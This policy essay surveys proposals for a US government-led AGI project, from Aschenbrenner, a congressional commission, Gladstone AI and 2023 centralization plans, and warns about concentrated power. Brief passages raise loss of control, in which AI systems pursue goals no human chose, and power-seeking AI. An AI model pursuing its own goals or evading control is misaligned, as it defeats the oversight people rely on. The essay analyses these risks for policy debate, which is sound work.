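# A US National AGI Project and the Risk of Concentrated Power: What AI Safety Researchers Warn About

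## What a national AGI project would be

A national AGI project is a US effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) under government direction. AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people across all mental tasks. Superintelligence, sometimes shortened to ASI, is AI far more capable than the best human experts in nearly every field. The usual model for a national project is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended an AGI programme modelled on it.

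Private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google currently train the most capable AI models. In late 2026, those models write software, carry out research tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and prove theorems that mathematicians had long failed to prove. The companies' leaders still mostly speak of AGI as something yet to come. Training produces a file of numbers, called the model weights, and anyone who copies that file has the model.

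Alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as intended, remains unsolved. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) warns in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that researchers may not solve it before AGI arrives, which many experts expect to happen within a few years.

### The forms it could take

In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expects a national AGI project to be closer to the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or to a joint venture into which the AI companies merge more or less voluntarily. A national project need not have the fenced laboratories and government-employed scientists that the phrase "Manhattan Project" suggests.

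*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, a 2025 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, offers the most usable test of whether a project is government-led. The government must decide whether and when to start and stop developing the model, and must also acquire the finished model, so that it can deploy its own copy as it sees fit. Much state involvement doesn't meet this test. If the White House receives a daily report on a company's training run and can halt it, but the company keeps the model, the government is only overseeing the project. A law could also require companies to hand over a copy of any militarily important model once they have trained it, which would give the government the AI without its having directed the development.

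The institute sorted government-led projects into five forms. It asked six professional forecasters and five specialists in US AI policy how likely the US was to use each form to build the first AI that speeds up research on AI algorithms tenfold (a rough stand-in for AGI). They answered on the assumption that the US builds one by 2035.

| Form | Who trains the AI | Who commands the finished AI | Average forecast |
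|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium or merger | Two or more laboratories, private or public, under government coordination | The government, with whatever say the terms leave to the members | 14% |
| Single contractor | One company, under a contract it signed willingly | The government commands its copy; the company may keep another | 9% |
| Government laboratory | A laboratory that an agency owns or officials run | The agency | 4% |
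| Nationalization | A company starts the work and a government laboratory finishes it | The agency that took over | 4% |
| Legal compulsion | One company, under a legal order such as one based on the Defense Production Act | The government commands its copy; the company may keep another | 3% |

The forecasts sum to 34%, but they are uncertain. Participants' 90% intervals ran on average from 11% to 61%, and the three-hour workshop hardly changed anyone's forecast. The historical cases that the organizers handed out also give mixed evidence. The government led 78% of the American megaprojects in the sample, but only 23% of the notable AI developments.

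By definition, the government commands the AI in all five forms, but they differ in whether anyone outside the government can still refuse. A contractor with its own copy of the weights, its own lawyers and staff who are free to resign can bargain, while a government laboratory has no such outsider. Nationalization could also be a smaller event than the word implies, because under the institute's definition, transferring only an unfinished model's weights would count, even if the company continued to exist.

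The participants gave a 46% chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control a government-led project, and a 54% chance that a civilian body such as the Department of Energy would. That choice would affect the project's culture and secrecy more than who has the final say, since the heads of all these bodies answer to the president unless Congress legislates otherwise.

### What the Manhattan Project was like

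People who invoke the Manhattan Project tend to picture, mostly accurately, a government that spent without regard to cost, put one army officer in charge, told each worker only what the job required, and kept the project secret from Congress and even the vice president.

Franklin Roosevelt approved full-scale plants for the Manhattan Project in December 1942, and by the end of the war the project had spent about $2.2 billion, according to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), an official history from the Department of Energy. Nobody knew which method of making bomb material would work, so the project spent much of that money building plants for several methods at once. It also skipped the pilot plants that ordinary manufacturing practice required. This led to months of leaks, short circuits and shutdowns, but the project had enough money to absorb them.

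The Army took command of the Manhattan Project in 1942 and that September put Leslie Groves, an engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon, in charge. Groves answered to a committee of three, drawn from the Army, the Navy and the government's civilian research office. The committee reported to a small policy group, which reported to the president. The scientists who had started the effort now played a supporting role. Although the project is the standard example of a state project, it relied heavily on private contractors. DuPont took on the plutonium work, and Tennessee Eastman ran one of the uranium plants.

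Groves wanted information divided as strictly as authority. Historian Alex Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data* describes a demand for total compartmentalization, or "need-to-know", and a 1943 memo in which J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, tried to find a middle ground for the scientists there. Many employees learned what they had been making when the radio reported the bombing of Hiroshima. Information still leaked. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) reports that counterintelligence agents handled more than 1,500 cases of classified information reaching people without authorization, most of them apparently careless talk, and about 100 cases of suspected espionage.

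Congress paid for all this, mostly without knowing what the money was for. In 1944 it unknowingly authorized $800 million for the bomb, according to Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, explained in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945) that the money came from funds Congress had voted to the Army's Corps of Engineers and from a general fund for "Expediting Production". When officials needed more, they mentioned the project in general terms to a subcommittee in closed session. Patterson told one subcommittee that the project had spent $1.2 billion, and declined to answer several other questions.

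By then about 120,000 people worked at the sites, and members of Congress were hearing rumours of waste. The Truman Committee, a Senate body that investigated war spending, decided to visit the plant in Washington State, but the War Department turned it away. Albert Engel, a congressman on the subcommittee for military appropriations, threatened to demand an investigation. Patterson met Engel and said he did not know what the project was. Afterwards he advised showing Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy Engel for the time being.

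A few legislators knew more. In *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, Groves (1945) names four senators and three House leaders whom Roosevelt had allowed officials to tell about the project's general purpose. Progress reports were delivered by hand and returned to Groves, so that all the papers were kept in one place.

Henry Wallace, vice president until January 1945, learned of the uranium research in 1941 and sat on its policy group. His successor, Harry Truman, knew nothing about it as vice president. The War Department had turned away his committee, and he was briefed only after Roosevelt's death made him president, as the National Constitution Center recounts in *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project* (2018).

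Gosling calls the Manhattan Project's secrecy a blessing in disguise, because it let the project's leaders make decisions "with little regard for normal peacetime political considerations". Groves needed little beyond the White House's support. This freedom helped the project move quickly, but it also worries people who fear concentrated power.

### Where the comparison fails

Officials now often compare AI development to the Manhattan Project. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Rebecca Gibbons (2026) collects this and other examples and argues that nuclear comparisons are misdirecting AI policy.

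One difference Gibbons discusses between nuclear weapons and AI is public release. Governments keep the bombs they build, but AI companies release their models to the public, and the harm comes later, when a user misuses one. Gibbons quotes two other analysts who see no nuclear equivalent to the public release of a "generally usable, improvable, and potentially transformative capability". Groves was hiding something that nobody outside the Manhattan Project had used. A national AGI project would have to take over products that businesses and households already depend on, or develop its own systems alongside them.

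The ownership is different too. In the 1940s Washington created a new industry and owned the result. In 2025 the Trump administration launched the Genesis Mission, a plan to combine Energy Department resources with those of large technology companies. *Likening Trump's AI mission to Manhattan Project is sadly mistaken*, a commentary in the South China Morning Post, objected that the state had gone from owner to tenant.

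The historian Adam Tooze argues in *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization* (October 2026) that the main difference from the Manhattan Project is political economy, because private fortunes and debt drive the AI race and the stock market now depends on it. Share prices would not have moved if Roosevelt had cancelled the bomb in 1942, but a president who halted or seized frontier AI development today could cause a crash. This counts against sudden public ownership, and perhaps in favour of contracts and negotiated mergers, which would let shareholders keep some of their investment's value.

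The difference between nuclear weapons and AGI that matters most for power is that AGI, by definition, could do the mental part of the jobs a government depends on. A bomb can only destroy or threaten to destroy, so a government with a thousand bombs still needs clerks, police, engineers and soldiers to get anything done from day to day. The nuclear analogy therefore understates how valuable control of AGI would be.

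Gibbons does find one part of the comparison useful. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and most Americans tell pollsters they are uncomfortable with that. The head of a frontier company who decides to release a powerful model is likewise one person making a choice that could eventually harm millions. Power is therefore already concentrated without a national project. Such a project would move that power from company heads to officials, and its design would determine whether more people shared it.

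### Why obedient AI does not solve the problem

AI safety researchers use "power concentration" to mean that a few people gain control over decisions that many independent people and institutions used to share. It is easy to confuse with two other dangers. One is loss of control, in which AI systems pursue goals that no human chose and people cannot stop them. The other is that a foreign rival, usually China in these discussions, builds AGI first and dictates terms to everyone else.

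A national AGI project could avoid technical failure and stay ahead of foreign powers, and still end badly. For example, the US could reach AGI two years before China with a system that always obeys its operators, and a president could then use it to spy on judges and rig an election.

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), the research group Forethought treats the dangers separately because a single project might lower one while raising another. For example, it asks whether better odds of beating China would be worth a higher risk of dictatorship at home, but reaches no confident answer. Hastings-Woodhouse divides the dangers differently, opening with misuse, loss of control and upsets to the international balance of power, and separately including a power grab from inside the project among the emergencies its staff should prepare for.

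Alignment research alone does not remove the risk of concentrated power. In the narrow engineering sense, an aligned system does what its operators want, and does it well even if what they want is illegitimate. Large organizations have always had a crude protection against such abuse because their leaders depend on staff who can refuse, resign, stall or talk to a reporter. The Manhattan Project needed 120,000 workers and could not keep all of them quiet. This protection weakens with each job that passes from a person to an obedient AI system, because fewer people are left who could refuse.

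The worry about concentrated power is greatest if alignment succeeds, because the outcome would then depend heavily on who controls the AI. If alignment failed badly enough, nobody would control it, and it would hardly matter who had been running the project.

Developers could align AI to the law or the interests of society rather than only to its operators' wishes, so that it refused an order to rig an election. This would help, and an AI that firmly refused such orders might be a better check than a frightened civil servant. But someone has to decide which orders the AI refuses, and whoever controls the training and the weights can change that decision later. Forethought expects competition to give companies some reason to show customers that their systems do not secretly favour the developer, and rival companies employ people with the skill to notice if they do. A single project would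 lose that commercial incentive, and fewer outsiders would be able to detect a change in whose interests the AI serves.

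## The calls for a government-led AGI project

AI researchers in Silicon Valley had discussed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years before the idea reached a wider public in 2024, according to *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025). Leopold Aschenbrenner published his essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, and a congressional commission recommended an AGI programme that November. In April 2025, the consultancy Gladstone AI released *America's Superintelligence Project*, a study of how the government could run such a programme.

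The three documents make different claims. Aschenbrenner mainly predicts a government project, while the commission asked Congress to start one. The Harrises worked out what a project would need if the government launched one, and warned that it would put unprecedented power in a few hands. Agreement among the three is weaker evidence than it looks, because they did not reach their views independently. The Harrises cite both earlier documents as signs of growing support for government involvement, and they interviewed insiders at the kind of company Aschenbrenner had just left.

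### Aschenbrenner's prediction and his argument

At OpenAI, Aschenbrenner worked on superalignment, the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than humans. He wrote an internal memo criticizing the company's security, and OpenAI later fired him, allegedly for leaking sensitive information. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) noted that he had already founded an investment firm focused on AGI when his 165-page essay came out. He therefore stood to profit if he was right about how fast AI would advance.

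Aschenbrenner writes in *Situational Awareness* that his main claim is "not normative, but descriptive": the US will have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expects officials to ignore the matter for too long and then move very fast, as they did with Covid. In late February 2020, New York's mayor was still encouraging people to see Broadway shows, and within weeks Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of national income. The atomic bomb project also started slowly. Enrico Fermi, whose experiments led to the first reactor, waited months for an early grant of $6,000.

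In Aschenbrenner's forecast, frightening demonstrations push the government to act, as Covid hospital admissions did in 2020. An AI might help a novice make a bioweapon or break into critical systems by itself, or investigators might discover Chinese spies inside the leading companies. Around 2026 or 2027, officials start asking whether they need a Manhattan Project for AGI. The companies then merge more or less willingly, Congress approves trillions of dollars for chips and electricity, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site, with superintelligence following by 2030.

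In the same chapter, Aschenbrenner also calls the project the only sane option. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* describes him as both calling for a project and expecting one. The two claims need different tests, because the government might never start a project that it should, or might start one that it shouldn't. A forecast like this can also help bring about a project if officials read it and decide they should start one.

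Aschenbrenner's argument for government control starts from the military importance of superintelligence. He thinks it will probably make the whole American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, and that a lead of months could decide a conflict. His examples include superhuman hacking and swarms of stealthy drones that could destroy a country's nuclear forces before it used them. If he is right, AGI should be classed with nuclear weapons rather than the internet, despite its civilian uses. The rest of his argument depends on this, since the government would have no reason to put an ordinary chatbot company under military protection. But a decisive lead in software would bring victory in war only if factories could produce the new weapons in time and a rival's existing missiles no longer worked as a deterrent. Neither is obvious, and in this chapter he mostly treats both as settled by earlier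 parts of the essay.

Another argument for a government project is the risk of theft, since an American lead would be worth little if Chinese agents could copy the model weights. Aschenbrenner doubts that any private company could hold out against the full effort of a state's spies. Keeping them out would take extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work inside secure government-approved rooms, limits on researchers' freedom to leave, and armed protection for the data centres. Much of this can come only from a government. Aschenbrenner thinks that security alone is in some sense enough to require a government project, though that inference seems too quick to me.

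The companies need protection, so intelligence agencies should help guard them. The agencies could guard several companies at once without deciding what any of them builds.

Aschenbrenner also doubts that competing companies would slow down when safety required it. He wants the leading developer to be able to "spend some of our lead", which means using a few months' advantage over China to solve alignment problems before training the next system. A company that did this alone would lose its advantage to its American competitors. He imagines officials who have ambiguous alignment test results and an intelligence report that China has just stolen the weights, and who must decide whether to delay a training run by three months. He thinks ordinary regulation would be far too slow for such decisions, though he isn't confident a government project would handle them competently either. A national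 project would also still be racing China, so merging the companies would remove only the domestic pressure to move quickly.

Events in September 2026 count partly against Aschenbrenner on this point. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, OpenAI joined Anthropic in pledging to do so and paused training of its most capable models, and on September 29 leading executives signed a safety accord with President Trump. Rival companies can evidently promise restraint without merging. But the measures were voluntary, and Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. Aschenbrenner doubted that companies would keep such promises when doing so meant losing, and a few weeks of pledges are not enough to tell whether he was right.

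His remaining argument, about who would command superintelligence, bears most directly on concentrated power. He finds it "quite plausible" that a chief executive with superintelligence could overthrow the US government, and he compares private control to giving Elon Musk the final say over the nuclear arsenal. Company boards don't reassure Aschenbrenner, because the special governance structures at AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested". He presumably means OpenAI's nonprofit board, which dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Altman returned within days.

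Government institutions have centuries of practice at keeping power in check. Aschenbrenner points out that the American military could already kill most of the country's civilians or seize power if it wanted to. He credits courts, laws, elected officials and generals who refuse illegal orders with preventing this, not private companies with their own arsenals. He calls this a Burkean argument, after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician who trusted long-lived institutions over new designs.

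In a footnote, he writes that a chief executive planning a coup wouldn't need employees' cooperation, because AI would already have replaced most of them. The same would be true of whoever ran a government project with the same AI, which weakens his argument. It keeps some force because courts and Congress would still exist, but generals who refuse illegal orders are a check only as long as orders have to pass through them.

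Aschenbrenner makes some concessions to the worry. He thinks Congress will have to take part, because of the cost and to provide checks and balances. He recalls that Congress and the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project (true of most legislators and of Truman, but not of Truman's predecessor, Wallace). "We probably shouldn't repeat that here," he writes, and he suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials. He also wants allied countries to join the project. His model is the Quebec Agreement, a secret wartime pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their nuclear work and promised not to use the bomb against others without each other's consent.

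Senate confirmation would give senators a say over who gets the job, but much less say over what that person does with it. Aschenbrenner raises but doesn't answer the harder questions of how the checks and balances would work and what a sane chain of command would look like, and he remarks that hardly anyone has tried to answer them. This is a large gap, because his case against the companies is that they lack a sane chain of command.

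### The commission's recommendation

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) has recommended that Congress set up and pay for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for AGI and acquire it. This is the first of 32 recommendations in USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 members voted for. Congress created the commission in 2000 to report on how trade with China affects national security. The commission can recommend laws but not make them, and ThePrint noted that it has a reputation for hawkish proposals.

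The commission's definition of AGI sets two different standards. It covers systems that are "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive ..." and that would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". (The copy on the commission's website, USCC's *Recommendations*, has "usurp" instead of "surpass".) A system that only equalled people would meet the first standard but not the second. Officials signing contracts for AGI would need to know which standard applied.

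The recommendation contains two measures. The first is broad multiyear contracting authority, with funding, for deals with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. Federal agencies usually receive funding one year at a time and normally cannot commit money that Congress hasn't yet approved. Multiyear authority lets an agency sign a single contract covering several years of work, which would make a company more willing to borrow money and build a data centre. Congress would lose some control, since the yearly funding vote is one of its best chances to question what it is paying for.

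The other measure is a "DX" rating for "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". It rests on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president allocate scarce goods and require companies to put defence orders first. A supplier must generally accept a rated order and fill it before its ordinary customers' orders. DX is the higher of two ratings, so DX orders also go ahead of those rated DO. If a chipmaker couldn't supply everyone, the project's contractors would get processors before other AI developers.

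The priority rating would give an administration considerable power over an industry in which access to chips limits what a company can train. The commission did not specify which items should get the rating or whose orders would qualify. An administration could use it to supply every frontier company that agreed to take part, or to favour one and leave the rest short of supplies.

The recommendation includes no alignment research, testing before deployment, reports to Congress or rules about who may command the finished system. It also doesn't mention protecting the weights from spies, which Aschenbrenner had considered almost sufficient reason for a project. The commission left it unclear whether the government would decide when training starts and stops, so the text doesn't establish whether the project would be government-led by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's test.

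The commission also offered little evidence that China was racing to build AGI. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told reporters that it was, but the 793-page report mentions AGI only a handful of times, always where it recommends that the US build it. China's best-known statement of intent, a 2017 State Council plan, is an ambitious industrial policy rather than a plan for AGI. It set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, with an industry worth a trillion yuan. The commission's report also repeatedly mentions "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and mistakenly describes OpenAI as a model rather than a company.

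Critics compared the claims about China to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in nuclear missiles. New intelligence later showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles and the US had dozens. The comparison is a fair warning about weak evidence, but it can't show that China had no AGI programme. A public plan from 2017 reveals little about what Chinese leaders privately wanted in 2024, and muddled terminology isn't evidence either way.

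Later testimony supports the critics. Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers' goal is "not to achieve AGI" but to put AI to use. The commission's own research staff had described something similar a month earlier. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that openly released Chinese models help the country's factories generate industrial data, which could give China an advantage even if American chip controls succeed. The Harrises, by contrast, write that China's announced spending on AI infrastructure, about $250 billion after adjusting for prices, "could be viewed" as a first move towards a national superintelligence strategy, though it is also consistent with ordinary infrastructure investment.

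Two commissioners explained their reasoning to Axios in early 2025, shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek startled Washington with a capable new model. Michael Kuiken, who had proposed the idea, said he had told his colleagues to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to report that China was ahead. This argument for precaution is reasonable up to a point, but it doesn't depend on anything China has actually done, so no finding about China could count against it. It also leaves out the possibility that China would start racing because the US had openly declared a race.

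Kuiken said that the project would have to work through contracts with AI companies, and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. He pointed out that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme had also worked through contracts. DuPont and Tennessee Eastman did work on the Manhattan Project under contract, but the Army gave them their orders and the government kept the bombs.

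Asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, Kuiken acknowledged risks and replied, "I'll take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week." That comparison doesn't address the fear about concentrated power, which is that an American AGI project might weaken American democracy. Randall Schriver, then the commission's vice chair, was not worried about the administration's reluctance to regulate and said complacency while China surged ahead would concern him more.

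### Gladstone's plan for a secure project

Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI wrote 62 pages on the kind of project the commission had recommended in one paragraph. Over 12 months they interviewed more than 100 specialists, including former special forces operators, intelligence professionals, researchers and executives at leading AI companies, data-centre builders and constitutional lawyers. They toured data centres with the former special forces operators to see how an attacker might get in, and spoke to dozens of congressional offices about what legislators would accept.

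Many of the sources are anonymous and the published version is redacted in places, so readers cannot verify much of it. People who agree to talk to security consultants about AI theft are also more likely than their colleagues to be worried about it. Still, this may be the best public evidence on some of these questions, because companies rarely disclose thefts.

The Harrises conclude that Chinese intelligence has "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier company, and that other states probably have too. In an earlier investigation, from 2022 to early 2024, insiders told them that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. One researcher passed on a running joke that his employer was "the leading Chinese AI lab". The 2025 study documents less dramatic cases, including a former Google engineer who took AI trade secrets to Chinese firms and state-backed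 hackers who obtained a Microsoft key that opened encrypted customer data. These cases show that China steals from American technology companies, but the claim about weights depends on what the insiders said.

The weaknesses are in both staff and hardware. A large share of researchers at American frontier companies are Chinese nationals, and Chinese intelligence is known for pressuring people through their family and money in China. Data centres depend on Chinese-made components that a manufacturer could rig for spying or sabotage, and most advanced AI chips come from Taiwan. Moving those supply chains to the US would take years. The Harrises write that the companies have improved their security since the first investigation, but not enough to stop a determined state.

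The commission wanted Congress to fund a race, but the Harrises conclude that until someone secures the companies, "there is no lead for us to lose". Each American advance may reach China before it reaches the Pentagon, because China spies on American companies and US agencies do not. Intelligence professionals described to them a scenario in which an American company gets close to superintelligence, and China copies what it needs, quietly sabotages the company's further work, and lets its own firms finish building the system. In that case, American spending on faster development would partly fund China's programme.

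The Harrises therefore want security to come first in the design. They say a project would need a new data centre, designed from the start to keep out spies, and a counterintelligence campaign to disrupt rival projects abroad. They also warn that few officials will pay for such protection while superintelligence still sounds speculative, but that it can't be added at the last minute because secure chips and buildings take years to produce. Some of their recommendations could go ahead without a national project, so their case depends less on one than Aschenbrenner's does.

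According to one footnote, a former OpenAI researcher told the Harrises that the company's leaders understand the danger of theft but don't care, because falling behind would hurt them far more than any punishment for bad security. The researcher called this a guess. If it is right, weak penalties are part of the problem, and heavy legal penalties might improve security without a government takeover.

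The Harrises believe that whoever first builds and controls superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose their will on all rivals. Aschenbrenner uses much the same premise to argue that the government should control it. The Harrises also ask who in the government would have that control, and they do not share his confidence in old institutions. They write that superintelligence "would concentrate power in unprecedented ways" and that traditional checks and balances "weren't designed for this".

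They want mechanisms like the nuclear chain of command, so that no person or group could use the technology unchecked. That model would need some adjustment, because an American president can order a nuclear launch alone. They also concede that superintelligence may be impossible to control, in which case even a perfectly secure and accountable project would fail.

### What became of the calls

A year after calling for a Manhattan Project, the commission put other technologies first. Nine of the top ten recommendations in USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025) are public, and none of those nine proposes an AGI programme. The nearest equivalent is a "Quantum First" goal for the US to lead in quantum computing by 2030. On AI, the commission asked for tighter control of chips, including a rule that Chinese customers could use the most advanced exportable chips only by renting them through the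 cloud. The tenth recommendation, on competition with China in advanced technology, is classified, so it could conceivably contain an AGI programme without the public knowing.

By November 2026 Schriver and Kuiken, the two commissioners who had defended the idea to Axios, were the commission's chair and vice chair, according to the page for USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026). The commission still does not seem to have revived the idea. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of the 30 new recommendations, mentions no AGI programme. The AI proposals it describes include independent security assessments before sensitive American users adopt Chinese open-weight models, and a requirement that chip exporters certify that sales to China don't use up manufacturing capacity that American AI needs.

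According to the scorecard *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, by May 2026 most of Aschenbrenner's predictions about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on course, but most of his political predictions had not. The AI companies had not merged, Congress had not approved trillions of dollars, and the government had not used the Defense Production Act for an AGI project. His deadline runs to 2028, so the forecast could still come true.

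Private money may be part of the reason for the delay. The Manhattan and Apollo projects each cost about 0.4% of national income at their peaks, a share that The New Atlantis says would be roughly $100 billion a year today. Stargate, a private data centre venture led by OpenAI, has commitments for about that much investment each year. Only the government could pay for the bomb in 1942, but companies are now building AI on a comparable scale without waiting for Congress, so officials have less to offer them and less reason to hurry.

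The Energy Department's Genesis Mission is the closest thing to an official Manhattan Project for AI. President Trump launched it in November 2025 with an executive order that compares its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. The order directs the department to combine its supercomputers and scientific data in one platform, train AI models for science on it, and use AI agents to test hypotheses and automate research. The fields it lists include biotechnology, nuclear energy, critical materials and semiconductors.

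None of this amounts to a national AGI project. The order directs the department to work on scientific discovery, not AGI, and it gives officials no power to decide when a frontier company starts or stops training its general models, or to take the finished weights. For now, the companies keep their models, and the government is one of their partners and customers. But Genesis does bring the companies and the national laboratories into regular contact, and a later administration that wanted an AGI project would probably find those computers and contracts useful.

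## How AI safety researchers came to warn about a national project

People wanted a single AGI project before there was a plan for an American one to beat China. In 2023, several people who feared AGI proposed putting the most dangerous work in one place, mostly to slow it down or make it safer. By spring 2025, well-known AI safety researchers were warning that such a project could give a few people power over everyone else. Few people said they had changed their minds, although opinion in the field seems to have shifted.

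### Why a single project appealed

The main appeal of a national project was that it would end the race between companies. The investor Ian Hogarth (2023) reported in his Financial Times essay *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* that many people at the frontier of AI privately admitted they had no way to slow down together. Merging their employers would leave them with no domestic competitors.

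A single project would also be easier to stop. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) argued in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* that testing a finished model comes too late, because a system can improve rapidly during training. Somebody therefore has to watch the training and be able to abort it, which is simpler if it all happens at one site. One site is also easier to guard.

Another argument is that each additional AGI project adds another chance of catastrophe. A reader of Forethought's 2024 paper on centralization compared each project to drawing a ball from an urn that holds aligned and misaligned AIs. If each project has a 10% chance of producing an AI that causes a catastrophe, five independent projects have a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of producing at least one. Comparing that with the 10% risk from a single project assumes that one misaligned AI is enough to cause a catastrophe,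 and that a project with no rivals is exactly as careful as one with four.

Someone objected that one careful company might be enough to avert the danger, for example by publishing convincing evidence that standard training methods produce power-seeking AI. The reader replied that the government would then have to stop the other companies, which is also centralization. That is partly right, but a government can halt a training run without owning the resulting model. Much of the safety case for a single project is an argument for giving someone the power to halt training.

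### What the 2023 proposals would have centralized

Hogarth's proposal, a thought experiment he called The Island, would have moved every attempt to build "God-like AI" into one highly secure facility, cut off from outside networks. Attempts anywhere else would be illegal. Companies could sell a system "off-island" only once it was provably safe. Narrowly useful AI would stay outside the facility and be regulated much like new medicines. He cited the precedent of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, which an intergovernmental organization runs without a profit motive. He also urged the leading companies, including Anthropic, in which he owned a small stake, to coordinate or even merge.

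In May 2023 Samuel Hammond called in Politico for a Manhattan Project for AI safety, and he gave the details in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). Under his plan, the government would compel OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to cooperate in a joint venture, overseen by officials in the Energy Department or another civilian agency. Hammond sorted AI work into tiers by risk. Companies could carry on with nearly all their existing products. To train models somewhat more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, they would have to disclose their plans confidentially, accept outside audits and keep the weights private. Only the riskiest training would have to happen in secure, government-owned data centres.

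Hammond wanted the government to spend several billion dollars on models far more powerful than any company could justify building, including some that might be dangerous. Researchers could then study how such models fail before they became cheap. He admitted that this might lead directly to superintelligence, but said he would rather find out under controlled conditions. The Chinese government would find it hard to tell such a project apart from the race that the congressional commission recommended 18 months later.

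Hammond's proposal is also doubtful evidence of what AI safety researchers thought. The Center for Humane Technology's podcast later introduced him as having a different perspective from its usual guests, many of whom come from AI safety. Three days after his post, Salon's *Why we need a Manhattan Project for AI safety* (2023) proposed a "San Francisco Project" that would gather the best minds to work out how to build safe AI before AGI arrives. Pooling safety research is a much smaller step than pooling AGI development.

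The most complete plan, the MAGIC proposal of October 2023, would have made a single international facility the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested banning all other training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, roughly the amount that Hogarth's essay gives for the largest model of 2022. Member countries would order cloud companies to block bigger runs and restrict sales of AI chips to countries that stayed out. The facility would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, try to make them provably safe, and build stronger ones only if it succeeded.

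Researchers at the facility would work in separate compartments under "lifestyle monitoring". They could go to prison for disclosing classified information, and they could not do similar work after leaving. Hausenloy and colleagues discuss several weaknesses, such as that better algorithms could make the computing limit useless or that centralization could slow safety research. They don't discuss what would happen if the facility's directors, or the governments behind it, used the world's only advanced AI for their own ends. The staff rules would make such use harder to resist, since an employee who objected could neither speak freely nor join a rival.

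*Taking control* (2023) also proposed MAGIC and presented it as a way to give the world "democratic oversight" of dangerous AI. In practice, world leaders and AI experts would decide when it was safe for innovation to go ahead. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested that the US and China champion the project, though China's government does not answer to voters.

In 2023, people who worried about concentrated power worried mainly about companies having it. Hogarth was angry that "a small group of private companies" could make decisions affecting every life on Earth without democratic oversight. Hammond wanted the government to have its own computing facilities partly as a hedge against "runaway corporate power". Both treated public control as the remedy without examining how a government might abuse that control.

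### The replies to Aschenbrenner

Aschenbrenner's June 2024 essay predicted a single project with a different purpose, to keep the US ahead of China. The first replies raised several objections but did not emphasize the danger of an American dictatorship.

In *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, published on July 6, Maxwell Tabarrok (2024) accepted that AI would soon automate all mental work and matter greatly in war, but denied that nationalization follows. He pointed out that electricity is essential to every tank and missile, yet the government never took over the electricity industry. The government usually leaves the early stages of production open and keeps only the last few steps secret. Nuclear weapons are the exception, because the government oversees so much of their supply chain.

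Tabarrok thought the answer for AGI depended on how much work it would take to turn a general model into something militarily useful. He cited a software engineering test in which GPT-4 alone solved about 2% of the problems, while Devin, a product that added tools and instructions to a model, solved 14% to 23%. He conceded that governments would fight hard to lock everyone else out if AGI turned out to be a single system that could complete any task on command. AI companies now sell agents that handle long tasks with little help, so that condition is closer to being met than it was in 2024. The government has still mostly been a customer, as he expected.

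Nine days later, Gideon Futerman's *Against Aschenbrenner* (2024) criticized the description of AGI as a matter of national security, drawing on securitization theory from international relations. According to this theory, a problem becomes a security matter when someone with authority declares it a threat to survival and the relevant audience agrees. Governments can then take measures that normal politics would rule out. In Futerman's example, pollution from a coal plant near a border kills ten people a year in the neighbouring country. Nobody would expect that country to bomb the plant, but it might well bomb a launch site if a missile fired from there killed five people.

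As evidence, Futerman cited a 2023 doctoral thesis by Nathan Sears on how great powers had responded to ten possible threats to humanity, including nuclear weapons, the ozone hole and climate change. Sears found that the powers tended to fail when each put its own security first, and to do better when they agreed that all of humanity needed protection. Futerman counted 31 mentions of "national security" in Aschenbrenner's essay and six of "humanity".

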